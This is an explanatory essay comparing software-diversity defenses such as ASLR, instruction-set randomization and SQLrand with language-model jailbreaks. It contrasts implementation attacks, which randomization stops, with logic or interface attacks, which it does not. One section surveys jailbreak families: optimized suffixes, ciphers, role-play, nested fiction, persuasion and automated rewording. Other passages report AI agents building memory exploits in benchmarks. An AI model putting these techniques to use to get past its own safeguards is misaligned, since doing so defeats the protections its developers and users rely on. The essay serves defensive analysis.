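# Why randomization stops memory exploits but not logic flaws, and whether jailbreaks divide the same way

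## What are exploits and jailbreaks, and what does it mean to make their targets differ?

Software diversity is a computer security defense that makes copies of a program differ in their internal details, so that an attack built against one copy fails against the others. Most phones and personal computers use one form of it, address-space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads parts of a program at random memory addresses. The defense stops attacks that rely on those internal details, but not attacks that use what the program is meant to do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face attacks called jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks seem to depend on the internals of a single model, while others look like ordinary talk that might work on any system able to follow it.

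### Vulnerabilities, exploits and memory corruption

A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten, according to *Vulnerability* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles reports of security flaws. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A slightly wider definition is more useful for comparing programs with language models, in which an exploit is any input or procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. This definition covers both a line of text typed into a form and a jailbreak.

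A vulnerability can come from a program's design or its implementation. CERT/CC counts design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities alongside software defects, and some of the definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, list design and implementation separately. Implementation means how a program carries out its task, including which memory addresses it uses, in what order its instructions run, and how it lays out its data. Semantics means what the program does according to the rules of its programming language, regardless of implementation.

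The classic implementation-level attack is memory corruption, in which the attacker uses a programming error to change the contents of a running program's memory. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, gives the buffer overflow as a popular example. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory, a buffer, to hold a user's name. If neither the program nor the language checks the name's length (C does not), a longer name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it. Many buffers are on the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps the working data of each function in progress. The function's return address, the location from which the processor will continue when the function finishes, is stored nearby. An attacker who overwrites that address can choose what code runs next.

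*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) calls scripts of this kind "brittle", because the attacker must know both the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the exact location of the code to run. If either changes, the overflow will probably crash the program instead of giving the attacker control of it.

Memory corruption is an old kind of flaw that attackers still exploit. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, calls such flaws a serious risk to critical infrastructure and recommends programming languages that rule them out. MITRE's annual ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts writing outside a buffer's bounds fifth, down from second the year before. It also links that weakness to 12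 flaws in the catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, more than any of the four weaknesses ranked above it. One of those four is missing authorization, where a program fails to check whether a user may do what they ask, and rearranging memory would not fix that.

### One exploit, every copy

Software companies ship identical copies of a program because they are cheap to make, test and support. Identical copies also save attackers work. As Larsen and colleagues describe it, an attacker downloads the program that his victims run, probes his own copy until he finds a vulnerability, builds an exploit, and then uses it on every machine with that program. In *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) make the same point about code reuse, a technique that strings together fragments of the program's own instructions instead of bringing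 in new ones. The attacker has to list the addresses of useful fragments, and he only has to do this once if all copies are the same.

Computer scientists noticed early that differences between machines can limit an attack. After the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988, an analysis published the next year observed that only a few types of machine had been open to infection. Cohen (1993), *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed creating such differences on purpose. Lecture slides of the same title quote his diagnosis that attacks succeed largely because defense is static while attack is dynamic. His method was to generate equivalent programs automatically, meaning programs that always produce identical outputs from identical inputs. One can swap an instruction for another with the same effect, reorder instructions, rename variables or insert garbage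 code without changing what the program does. Homescu and colleagues quote Cohen as writing that the ultimate defense is to make an attack so complex that it is not worth carrying out, even if it could eventually succeed.

Forrest and colleagues built what Homescu and colleagues believe was the first practical version. They modified gcc, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), so that whenever a function asked for more than 16 bytes on the stack, the compiler added a random 8 to 64 extra bytes, in multiples of 8. They then tried a published overflow attack on lpr, the Linux printing command. It failed because its input was prepared for a buffer of the original size, and it did not overwrite the return address. The running times of two test programs hardly changed, and they reported 10 to 15 percent more stack use.

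The padding gave little protection. It had eight possible sizes, which is three bits of entropy (the number of random bits an attacker must guess, where n bits give 2^n possibilities), so one guess in eight about a given buffer would be right. The paper also notes a gap in its demonstration. An overflow has to reach the return address and then send the processor to a known location, and the padding disturbed only the first step. Linux kept another copy of the attacker's input at a highly predictable address, which the padding did not move.

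The paper's lasting contribution was a rule for deciding what to vary. A programming language fixes some properties of a program and leaves others open. Forrest and colleagues called the fixed part "the box" and proposed randomizing everything outside it, which in practice had nearly always been the same. This does no harm to correct programs, which never rely on those properties, but it breaks exploits that do. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that many exploitable holes lie entirely inside the box, in programs that behave exactly as the language defines.

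### The monoculture dispute

The same worry reached a wider public in a dispute over Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that a world running one operating system was exposed to cascade failure, in which an attack spreads unchecked from machine to machine. It cited a market estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread fast because their makers had to guess so little about the target. Spare machines do not help against such worms, since they have the same flaw. The report called for governments to cap any one operating system at half of the installations in a critical industry or in government itself.

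The report's publisher was a trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), although the association insisted that the authors had reached their views independently. Daniel Geer, the lead author, left his post as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake around the day of publication, and the firm announced that it did not share the report's opinions. Three years later Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code from machine to machine, and Geer felt vindicated, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Vista did ship with ASLR, but this was Forrest's kind of diversity, in which copies of one product differ, while Geer and colleagues had asked for different products.

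*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, a 2010 essay by Bruce Schneier, who co-authored the 2003 report, makes three objections to the report's argument. First, machines with the same operating system already differ in their patches, firewalls and antivirus programs, and he argues that this is why the Storm worm hit between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Storm spread largely through emails that tricked people into opening an attachment, so its reach depended on human caution as well as on differences between machines. Second, diversity is expensive. A company that runs half Windows and half Linux needs expertise in both, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by amateurs. Third, two varieties are little better than one, which weakens the case for the proposed cap, since an exploit for a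 system with half the market still reaches half the machines. Schneier adds that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so a mixed network can be easier to enter.

The last point and Geer's warning are both right, but they concern different losses. If each of k different systems has an exploitable flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them have one is p^k, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10 percent, going from one system to two cuts the chance that every system is exploitable from 10 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance that at least one is from 10 percent to 19 percent. Diversity therefore suits a defender who fears losing everything at once, but not one who would be ruined by a single break-in.

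Much of the cost objection doesn't apply to automated diversity, because every copy looks the same to its administrator. Homescu and colleagues priced a million distinct builds of Firefox at roughly $7,000 to $13,500 at Amazon's April 2013 rates, about a cent per copy. But Schneier also remarked that computers on a network have to share protocols and file formats to communicate, and that nobody can be too different from everyone else and remain on the internet. That limit still applies to automated diversity.

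### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, using billions of learned numbers, called weights, to compute which fragment is likely to come next. Without safeguards, it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one, so developers add them. In refusal training, they use examples and ratings to adjust the weights until the model declines certain requests. This produces a tendency spread across the weights, not a list of rules that an engineer could read or correct. A system prompt consists of instructions that the company running the service places ahead of the user's message. The model processes it as text, much as it processes the message. Input and output classifiers are separate models that score the request and the answer, respectively, and block what they classify as forbidden.

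Jailbreaks try to get past one or more of these. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. Its catalog is more useful than its theory of causes, which treats jailbreaking as a "structural hallucination" even though a jailbreak may well obtain accurate instructions. Researchers usually measure a method by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as obtaining the forbidden help. The judge may be a person, another model or a list of refusal phrases, and a lenient judge can make a weak method look strong.

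One family of jailbreaks uses optimized suffixes. An automated search, often guided by the weights of a model the attacker can inspect, tries strings of characters at the end of a request until the model complies. The resulting string usually reads as gibberish, and it is the closest jailbreak equivalent to an exploit full of memory addresses. If it works only because of one model's weights or internal coordinates, it is a model-specific jailbreak.

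Ciphers and encodings disguise the request instead. Chen and colleagues describe CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request so that the model fails to recognize its harmful intent, and ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as pictures made of typed characters. Both exploit the model's ability to understand requests that its safeguards don't recognize.

The remaining families are semantic jailbreaks, which work through the meaning of ordinary language. In role-play, the attacker assigns the model a character who is supposedly exempt from the usual rules. Hypothetical framing puts the request in a story or thought experiment, and one method in the survey nests fictions inside fictions, getting a little closer to the attacker's goal at each level. Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply, such as a claim of authority, an emergency or a good cause.

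Attackers freely combine the families. ReNeLLM, another method in the survey, has a language model reword a request without changing its meaning, then places the result inside a task such as completing code or filling in a form. Attackers can therefore already diversify their prompts automatically and with little effort. A team led by Kang reasoned that a model that follows instructions resembles an ordinary computer program, so it adapted obfuscation, code injection and virtualization attacks from computer security and kept their names.

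The resemblance is limited because Forrest's rule relies on a programming language's definition to separate what a program must do from what is arbitrary, and nobody has written such a definition for a language model. Its developer may publish rules of conduct, but the weights only approximate them. When the model departs from those rules, it is hard to tell whether the cause is an accident of one training run or a misunderstanding that any model trained on human writing would share.

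### Universal and transferable

Writers often confuse universal jailbreaks with transferable ones. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests to the same system, while a transferable jailbreak, made for one model, also works on another. A role-play script that unlocks nearly every forbidden topic on one chatbot but fails completely on its rival is universal but not transferable. A phrasing that extracts one particular recipe from five companies' models is transferable but not universal. An overflow exploit that works on every copy of a program corresponds to a transferable jailbreak, and making targets differ is meant to prevent this kind of transfer. Making other systems different does not stop a universal jailbreak that an attacker has developed on the system he is attacking.

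Exploit writers and jailbreakers can also differ in where they practice. The exploit writer whom Larsen and colleagues describe needs an identical copy of the target to probe. Someone attacking a model with published weights can download one. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot doesn't need a copy, because he can practice on the same system everyone else uses, at least until the company closes his account. Millions of customers using one set of weights come closer to a true monoculture than Windows did, since Windows machines at least had different patches and firewalls.

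A developer could break up that monoculture in several ways, at very different costs. Rewording a system prompt costs almost nothing. Changing how a service processes its input, or which classifier screens it, costs more. Training a large model again from a new random start costs millions of dollars, whereas another build of Firefox cost a cent. How much protection these changes provide depends on which jailbreaks rely on details that a developer can vary.

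## How does randomizing memory layout stop an exploit, and how much does it buy?

Researchers can state the strength of ASLR more exactly than that of other ways of making copies of a program differ, because it depends on a random number whose size they can measure. According to *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011), the PaX project first built ASLR for Linux in 2000, and Windows gained it with Vista in 2007. To overwrite a return address, an attacker needs its distance from the buffer, which Forrest and colleagues had varied, and the new address to write there, which ASLR hides.

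### What the attacker's input has to contain

To take control by overflowing the name buffer, the attacker sends enough filler to reach the return address, followed by the address of code he wants to run. On older systems, this could be code he had included in the input. Many systems now won't run anything stored in memory that the program can write to, so attackers use code the program has already loaded. They often choose libc, the standard C library, which Unix programs normally load and which contains functions for running other programs.

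Without randomization, the attacker can read libc's address off his own machine. With ASLR, the system picks a random offset when it loads the program and adds it to the starting address of a whole area of memory. PaX did this separately for the program's own code and data, the area that holds libraries, and the stack. Everything within an area shifts by the same amount. Suppose a function is at address 5,000,000 on the attacker's machine, and the victim's libraries have shifted by 12,288,000 bytes. The function is now at 17,288,000, so an exploit that sends the processor to 5,000,000 misses it. The victim's own program can still call the function because the loader uses the offset to fill in the right address.

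An exploit that uses the wrong address usually crashes the program because most of the address space is empty. *Oreo* (2024) explains that code or data usually occupies much less space than the region in which ASLR can place it. A processor sent to an empty address raises an error, and the operating system ends the program. Evans and colleagues count this as a success for the defender, since a crash interrupts the service but doesn't expose or corrupt confidential data.

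### Scrambling the instructions

Instruction-set randomization hides how a program's instructions are encoded, rather than where they are in memory. It typically scrambles them with XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key twice restores the original. If an instruction byte is 10110100 and the key is 01100110, the scrambled byte is 11010010, and XORing that with the key gives 10110100 again.

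Evans and colleagues describe a version called RISE, by Barrantes and co-authors. When a program loads, RISE XORs every byte of its code with a random byte. An emulator, which is software that stands in for the processor, then unscrambles each instruction just before executing it. RISE never scrambled the code that an attacker injects, so unscrambling it produces nonsense.

This protects only against attackers who inject their own code. An attacker who reuses libc doesn't need the key, because the system has already scrambled libc correctly. The idea does carry over to other languages. Evans and colleagues mention defenses that attach random tags to the commands a program sends to its database, so commands a user injects lack the tag. Putting random markers around untrusted text in a language model's prompt is a similar idea.

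### The defense as a secret key

Evans and colleagues describe all such defenses with one model. Instead of running a service S, the defender picks a random key k and runs a transformed version, S_k. For every legitimate input x, S_k(x) ≈ S(x), meaning the two behave alike in every way the service's users care about. For an attack a that the defense targets, S(a) is a takeover, but S_k(a) is something harmless, such as a crash. In ASLR the key is the set of offsets, and in instruction-set randomization it is the string of random bytes.

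S_k still has the flaw in S. An attacker who knows k can adjust the attack a into a_k, which takes over S_k as a took over S. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the key is secret. If the key has n bits of entropy and the attacker knows nothing about it, a single guess is right with probability 1/2^n. The model also assumes that the attack depends on something k changes, so it doesn't cover an attack that needs no address.

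If an attack works for W keys instead of one, the chance that a guess succeeds rises to W/2^n. Attackers enlarge W by filling memory with many copies of the data they want the program to find, so that many addresses work. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR on desktop systems, gives the example of a flaw in the Linux program loader that researchers reported in 2023. The relevant memory area had 24.5 bits of entropy, or over 20 million possibilities. By repeating the same data across many pages, an attacker could raise the chance of a successful guess to 1 in 4,096, so that guessing would take about 14 seconds at 300 attempts a second.

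### Guessing 16 bits

*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known test of how much protection ASLR provides. Most computers then used 32-bit addresses, but PaX could randomize only 16 of those bits for libraries. The lowest 12 bits give a position within a page, the 4,096-byte block in which the system allocates memory, and the system can only move whole pages. PaX left the top 4 bits fixed so that programs could still obtain large unbroken stretches of memory. This left 2^16 = 65,536 possible positions for libc.

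Shacham and colleagues attacked the Apache web server running on Linux with PaX. The current version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. Apache hands incoming connections to child processes, which inherit their parent's memory layout. A wrong guess at an address in libc crashed one child, but the parent replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that address and try the next. A correct guess made the connection hang instead of closing at once. The attacker could then compute the other addresses in libc from that one.

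Such a search needs 65,536 probes at worst and about 32,768 on average. In ten trials it took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of this kind of randomization on 32-bit machines was to slow the spread of worms slightly.

A critic on Dailydave, a security mailing list, objected that the conditions were unrealistically favorable. The two machines shared a local network, Apache accepted 150 connections at once, and a convenient feature of Apache's stack meant the attack didn't have to guess another 24 bits. The network and the connections affect only the time. If an internet connection had made the attack a hundred times slower, the average would have risen from 216 seconds to about six hours. The objection about the stack is more serious. Shacham and colleagues themselves put the traditional search at 25 bits if the attacker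 can find the two offsets one after the other, and at 40 bits if he has to guess both together. The 216-second result therefore depends on a feature of Apache, but 16 bits is a fair measure for any flaw where the attacker needs only the position of a library.

PaX's developers had suggested pairing ASLR with a monitor that detects crashes and reacts. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work, because an administrator can't diagnose an attack in under four minutes, and a monitor that shuts the service down gives anyone who can cause a crash an easy way to take it offline. If the monitor tolerates up to nine crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute. An average search then takes only about two and a half days with 16 bits of entropy, but about 28 years with 28 bits (both figures are calculated from the guess rate). A monitor is therefore much more useful when the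 entropy is already high.

### Why a new layout for every attempt hardly helps

Choosing a new random layout after each failed guess keeps the attacker from ruling out possibilities, but Shacham and colleagues showed that this at most doubles his work. With a fixed layout, he tries the 2^n possibilities in turn and needs (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, because the right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. If the layout changes after every guess, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n regardless of what came before, so the average is 2^n. Adding one bit of entropy would have the same effect. For Apache, the average would rise from 32,768 probes to 65,536.

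An attacker who makes 65,536 guesses is certain to find a fixed 16-bit layout, but has a 37 percent chance of missing one that changes after every guess (arithmetic). The difference matters little if he can keep guessing.

The one-bit limit applies when a guess is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Re-randomizing helps more if the attacker can learn the key in pieces, because changing the key makes the pieces already found useless. Evans and colleagues describe Sovarel and co-authors' attack on instruction-set randomization, which tests a byte or two of the key at a time. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can confirm each byte separately needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

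How much this helps depends on how often the key changes. Under the assumptions of Evans and colleagues, an attacker has about 1 chance in 1,100 of finding all four bytes within 100 guesses. If the key changes after every 100 guesses, the attacker needs roughly 110,000 guesses, which by my arithmetic takes six minutes at 300 a second. They report that a system can change its instruction-set key every 100 milliseconds with an average slowdown of 14 percent. At the same speed, the attacker would get 30 guesses per key, and the attack would take a little over four hours. The key would have to change after every fourth guess to force the attacker to guess all four bytes at once.

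Randomizing both addresses and instructions can also stop an attacker from learning the key in pieces. An injected attack then has to get both right, and a crash doesn't reveal which guess was wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of 24 bits of address entropy and an instruction key that an attacker could otherwise test one byte at a time. With both defenses, the attacker has to guess 32 bits at once. If the attacker can test each defense separately, the total work is only the sum of the two searches. The combination adds nothing against an attacker who reuses existing code, because that attack doesn't need the instruction key.

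### What 64-bit machines changed

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit machines, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. I calculate that guessing 40 bits at the speed of their Apache attack would take over a century. They added that programs running in 32-bit mode on a 64-bit machine would be no safer than before.

Real systems fell short of 40 bits. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 bits for libraries on Linux, which means over 134 million attempts on average. Those 28 bits are 12 more than Shacham and colleagues faced, so the search takes 2^12 = 4,096 times as long. At the same probing rate, 216 seconds becomes 884,736 seconds, or about ten days. This figure is extrapolated from the 2004 result, not measured. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* calls such an attack impractical in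 most scenarios. That is reasonable for a monitored service, where ten days of crashes at about 150 a second would be hard to miss, but less reassuring for a neglected machine.

Not every part of memory gets 28 bits of entropy. *The Illusion of Randomness* estimated the entropy by recording where each system placed its code and data over millions of runs and thousands of restarts. The last column of the table is calculated, not measured, and uses the easier of the two targets.

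| System | Program's own code (bits) | Large libraries (bits) | Time to try every position, at 300 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, kernel 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | about 19 days |
| Linux, kernel 6.4 | 28.8 | 19.0 | about 30 minutes |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | about 7 minutes |
| macOS 13.4 on Apple's M1 chip | 11.6 | 12.2 or 15.6 (the study gives both) | about 10 seconds |

The drop on Linux was a side effect of a performance change. Since version 5.18, the kernel (the core of the operating system) has grouped small pages into larger blocks to speed up memory management. Large libraries now start at multiples of two megabytes, which fixes nine more bits of their address. Libc, the library attackers want most, is large enough to be affected.

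The researchers checked the estimate by installing an old, flawed version of sudo, the Linux command for running programs as administrator, and attacking it. Over 500 runs, a single attacking process needed 555,765 attempts on average and took just under 33 minutes. Eight processes in parallel took about four minutes. Linux chooses a new layout each time a program starts, so theory predicts an average of 2^19 = 524,288 attempts, close to the measured figure. Windows and macOS keep the same library positions until the machine restarts, so an attacker can rule out wrong guesses, as Shacham and colleagues did.

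The figure of 300 attempts a second is an assumption. The researchers saw between 30 and 500 on a single processor core of an ordinary computer. To keep guessing, an attacker also needs a program that restarts after each crash. An attacker who gets only one try at a victim's browser has a 1 in 2^17 chance, or about 1 in 130,000, against 17 bits of randomness, so even the weak entries in the table are a real barrier to that attacker.

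### One leaked address

An attacker who can't guess the offset may be able to work it out from a leaked address. ASLR shifts a whole area by a single offset, so distances within the area are the same as in the attacker's own copy. In the earlier example, if the attacker learns that some libc function is at 17,288,000, he subtracts the 5,000,000 he already knows and gets the offset. He can then calculate the address of everything else in that area, so his chance of a correct guess rises from 1/2^n to 1, however large n is.

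According to Evans and colleagues, programs can leak addresses in error messages, or by copying text without marking where it ends. When such a program later prints the text, it continues into neighboring memory, which may hold addresses. Red Hot Cyber's *Google Project Zero Researcher Reveals How to Bypass ASLR* (2025) reports that a member of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, described a way to obtain addresses remotely on Apple's systems. It applies to services that build objects from outside data and send those objects back in encoded form.

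Leaking an address from one area of memory can also make another area easier to find. Linux places the heap, where programs keep much of their working data, at a limited random distance from the program's code. *The Illusion of Randomness* puts the entropy of that distance at 13 bits, so an attacker who learns a heap address has 15 fewer bits to guess when looking for the code. At 300 attempts a second, the average search falls from about nine days to about 14 seconds (my calculation).

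Re-randomizing helps against a leak only if it happens before the attacker uses the leaked information. Evans and colleagues point out that an attacker can automate the attack that follows a leak, so the interval between re-randomizations may be no longer than two network round trips. Few services can tolerate the overhead of rearranging their memory that often.

### Shuffling smaller pieces

Finer-grained schemes try to limit what one leak reveals. Instead of sliding a library as a block, they reorder the functions inside it, change the order of variables, or put random padding between objects. Knowing where one function is then no longer reveals where the others are. The million Firefox builds that Homescu and colleagues priced were diversified this way by a compiler. Shacham and colleagues estimated that randomly ordering a library's functions at compile time adds 10 to 12 bits of entropy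 to what ASLR provides.

Compile-time shuffling leaves the layout the same until someone recompiles the program. Programs on one machine share their libraries, so any user of the machine, or any compromised program on it, can look up the order. Shuffling each time a program starts avoids this but is harder to do well. Programs can share a page of library code only if its contents are identical, so naive shuffling uses more memory. The program also needs a fast way to find the functions that have moved, and any table it uses for this becomes a target for attackers. In 2004 Shacham and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

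Shuffling at that scale wouldn't have stopped their own attack either, because the attack needed only one function, and shuffling the library made a single function's address no harder to guess. Shuffling works better against attacks that chain several functions or code fragments together. Even then, an attacker who can repeatedly make a program reveal its memory can map the new layout piece by piece.

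Evans and colleagues also discuss a design that needs no secret, the N-variant system. It runs two or more differently arranged copies of a service, sends every input to each copy, and raises an alarm if the copies behave differently. If one copy uses only addresses that start with 0 and the other only addresses that start with 1, no address is valid in both. An attack that depends on an absolute address must fail in at least one copy, even if the attacker knows both layouts. However, the system must run every request at least twice, and its operators must remove anything other than an attack that could make the copies behave differently, which is particularly hard for programs that do several things at once.

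### How well it holds now

Some current systems still leave parts of memory in predictable places. Unikernels, stripped-down systems that run a single application and its kernel in one address space, often omit ASLR. Instances of one unikernel, OSv, had nearly identical layouts until Wollman and Hastings added randomization for the application and some of its stacks (*Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, 2026).

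Android phones randomize the kernel's addresses, but on Google's Pixel phones anyone can still calculate an address for the kernel's data. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) gives two causes: Linux on the phones' type of processor keeps a second view of physical memory at a fixed address, and Pixel phones load the kernel at the same physical location every time they start. The researcher reported both, and the maintainers replied that this was intended behavior. An attacker who already has a foothold in the kernel can use the calculated address to read and change data, but can't run code at that address. Project Zero considers kernel ASLR unreliable against attackers who can already run programs on the device, but still useful against remote ones.

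Tests of AI agents give the most recent evidence on what ASLR and its companion defenses stop. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build working exploits for 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code) and in the Linux kernel. With standard defenses off and a limit of two hours per vulnerability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning on the defenses, including ASLR, reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

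A second benchmark, ExploitBench, comes closer to isolating randomization. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it replays the more advanced exploits against several randomized memory layouts, so that an exploit with a memorized address fails. Mythos Preview still managed to run its own code on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities in V8. These exploits must have found the addresses they needed while running, as one would expect of an attacker who relies on leaked addresses rather than guesses. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

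*CyberBinGym* (2026) took 20 programs that OpenAI's Codex agent had exploited and rebuilt them with several protections, including one that lets ASLR move the program's own code. Codex still found 15 of the vulnerabilities but completed only two exploits. The researchers caution that the drop also reflects variation between the agent's runs and failures in the test service. ASLR's share of the effect is unknown because they added all the protections at once. Both successful exploits had to deal with unknown addresses. In one, the agent worked out the relative layout from addresses in the program's own diagnostic messages. In the other, it used a leftover pointer into the program's code and kept guessing over new connections until one guess was right.

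## Which attacks work on every randomized copy?

Every exploit in the last section required the attacker to learn or guess a secret, usually an address. An attack that doesn't depend on anything the defender randomized needs no such secret, so it works on every copy at the first attempt.

### Why some attacks survive every key

A compiler that diversifies a program has the program's code but no description of its purpose. It therefore follows Forrest's rule and changes only behavior that the language leaves undefined, such as the effect of writing past the end of a buffer in C.

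In the model of Evans and colleagues, a defender runs S_k, a version of a service S transformed by a random key k. S_k has to treat every legitimate input as S does. The compiler can't know which inputs will be legitimate, so it preserves every operation the language defines, whatever input triggers it. If S handles an attack a using only defined operations, S_k carries out the same operations for every k, so S_k(a) ≈ S(a). An attack of this kind that succeeds against the original therefore succeeds against every copy.

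An attack that uses only defined behavior works for all 2^n keys, so it succeeds with probability 1, while an exploit that needs one exact address succeeds with probability 1/2^n. Adding entropy doesn't lower the first attack's chance of success. Evans and colleagues conclude that re-randomizing also gives no advantage against an attack that avoids everything the key changes.

### A thousand copies of one shop

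A hypothetical online shop sells a camera for $400. When a customer buys it, his browser sends the server an item number, a quantity and a price. The server multiplies the quantity by the price and charges his card. The programmer assumed that the price would always be the one on the page, but the customer controls his browser and can send a price of $1 instead.

Suppose the owner compiles the server a thousand times, each time with a different key. The copies store the price at different addresses and run their instructions in different orders, but they all read the number 1, multiply it by the quantity and charge $1. If a copy charged anything else, the compiler would have broken the program. The $1 charge comes from a logic flaw, an error in what a program is designed to do or allow. Such a flaw is present however the program is compiled or loaded.

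Suppose the server also has a buffer overflow, and that exploiting it requires guessing the position of a library, which has 16 bits of entropy. An attacker who tries once against each of the thousand copies has about a 1.5 percent chance of taking over any of them. With 28 bits, the chance is about 1 in 268,000, but the false price still works on all thousand copies. To fix the pricing flaw, the programmer has to make the server look up the price in its own records, which changes what the program does.

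### Resistable attacks and interface attacks

Pucella and Schneider formally defined this distinction in *Independence From Obfuscation* (2006). They call the tool that diversifies a program an obfuscator. It takes a program and a secret key and produces a variant, or "morph", with the same semantics but a different implementation.

Pucella and Schneider's definition compares the morphs' behavior, meaning the inputs they read and the outputs they produce. A resistable attack, relative to an obfuscator and a particular set of keys, is an input that produces a behavior in one morph that some other morph cannot produce. If the morphs are deterministic, this means that two of them respond differently to the same input. Differences in memory don't count, so if two morphs build the same data structure at different addresses, the results are equivalent.

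They illustrate this with a short program in a simplified version of C. Three inputs are harmless, but another makes the program write outside an array and change a neighboring variable to 42. If the obfuscator adds padding around the variables, that input writes somewhere else, and a different input is needed to change the variable. The original input is therefore a resistable attack.

They call an attack that produces equivalent behavior in every morph an interface attack, because it exploits the meaning, however poorly chosen, that the program's designers gave its interface. They consider mechanically generated diversity useless against such attacks and add that, without an independent specification, these attacks are "indistinguishable from ordinary program inputs".

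All thousand copies of the shop's program respond identically to an order at $1, just as they do to an order at $400, so comparing the copies can't separate theft from an ordinary purchase. The $1 price isn't suspicious in itself, since the shop might sell a damaged camera for that much. Calling the order an attack requires a rule from outside the program, such as "customers pay the listed price". But if the owner had written that rule in a form a computer could check, the server could check it without the thousand copies.

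The definition doesn't mention harm, so it also counts some innocent inputs as attacks. If a customer's very long name accidentally overflows a buffer and the copies respond differently, the name counts as a resistable attack. Whether an attack works on every copy depends on what the defender varies as well as on the attack. An input might have the same effect on three copies and a different effect on a fourth, so adding keys can turn an apparent interface attack into a resistable one.

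### Diversity as unreliable type checking

Pucella and Schneider compare diversity with strong typing, in which a language checks that a program uses data only in permitted ways. Java, for instance, stops a program that tries to write past the end of a buffer. Diversity usually has the same effect, because an attacker who doesn't know the layout will probably make the program do something illegal and crash. They therefore describe diversity as probabilistic type checking, in which a forbidden operation halts the program with some probability p. For an exploit that needs one exact address with n bits of entropy, p is about 1 − 1/2^n.

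Pucella and Schneider prove several results about how close randomization and type checking are. Suppose a system runs all the morphs for a fixed set of keys side by side and allows an output only if every morph is about to produce it. This system halts on exactly the resistable attacks for those keys. Pucella and Schneider count it as a type system, though an "admittedly unusual" one.

The match is no longer exact when there are infinitely many keys. For an obfuscator that rearranges memory, they prove that no computable check can stop exactly the inputs that some finite set of keys would expose. A computable check that stops all of them must also stop some inputs that behave identically in every morph. Strong typing, for example, would halt a program that reads past the end of an array and then ignores the value, although the program prints the same thing in every morph. They also describe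 a looser check that tracks whether output depends on a value obtained by misusing a pointer. It lets this program continue but is still slightly too strict.

So strong typing stops everything that this kind of randomization can stop, and does so every time. Pucella and Schneider give two reasons to randomize anyway. Much existing code is in languages without strong typing, and checking every array access takes time. Their theorems don't establish how large p is in practice. They acknowledge that the size of p matters most in deciding whether diversity is useful, and that it seems difficult to work out. The comparison with type checking remained central to the longer journal version, Pucella and Schneider (2010).

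Neither defense protects the shop from the false price. Rewriting the server in Java, or in any of the memory-safe languages that CISA recommends, would remove the overflow, but the server would still use the false price because multiplying it by a quantity is a valid operation.

### Randomizing a different language

SQL injection shows that one kind of randomization can stop an attack that another kind cannot. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. When a customer logs in, a badly written program pastes the name they typed into a ready-made command that looks up the matching account. An attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, such as a condition that is true of every account. The database receives a single string that doesn't mark which words came from the programmer and which from the attacker.

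ASLR doesn't help here, because the web server and the database work as designed at any address. In 2004, however, Boyd and Keromytis applied instruction-set randomization to SQL itself in *SQLrand*. Their tool adds a secret random number to every SQL keyword in the program's own commands. A proxy between the web server and the database accepts only keywords that carry the number, removes the number and passes the command on. An attacker who doesn't know the number can't write a valid keyword, so the proxy rejects the attacker's command.

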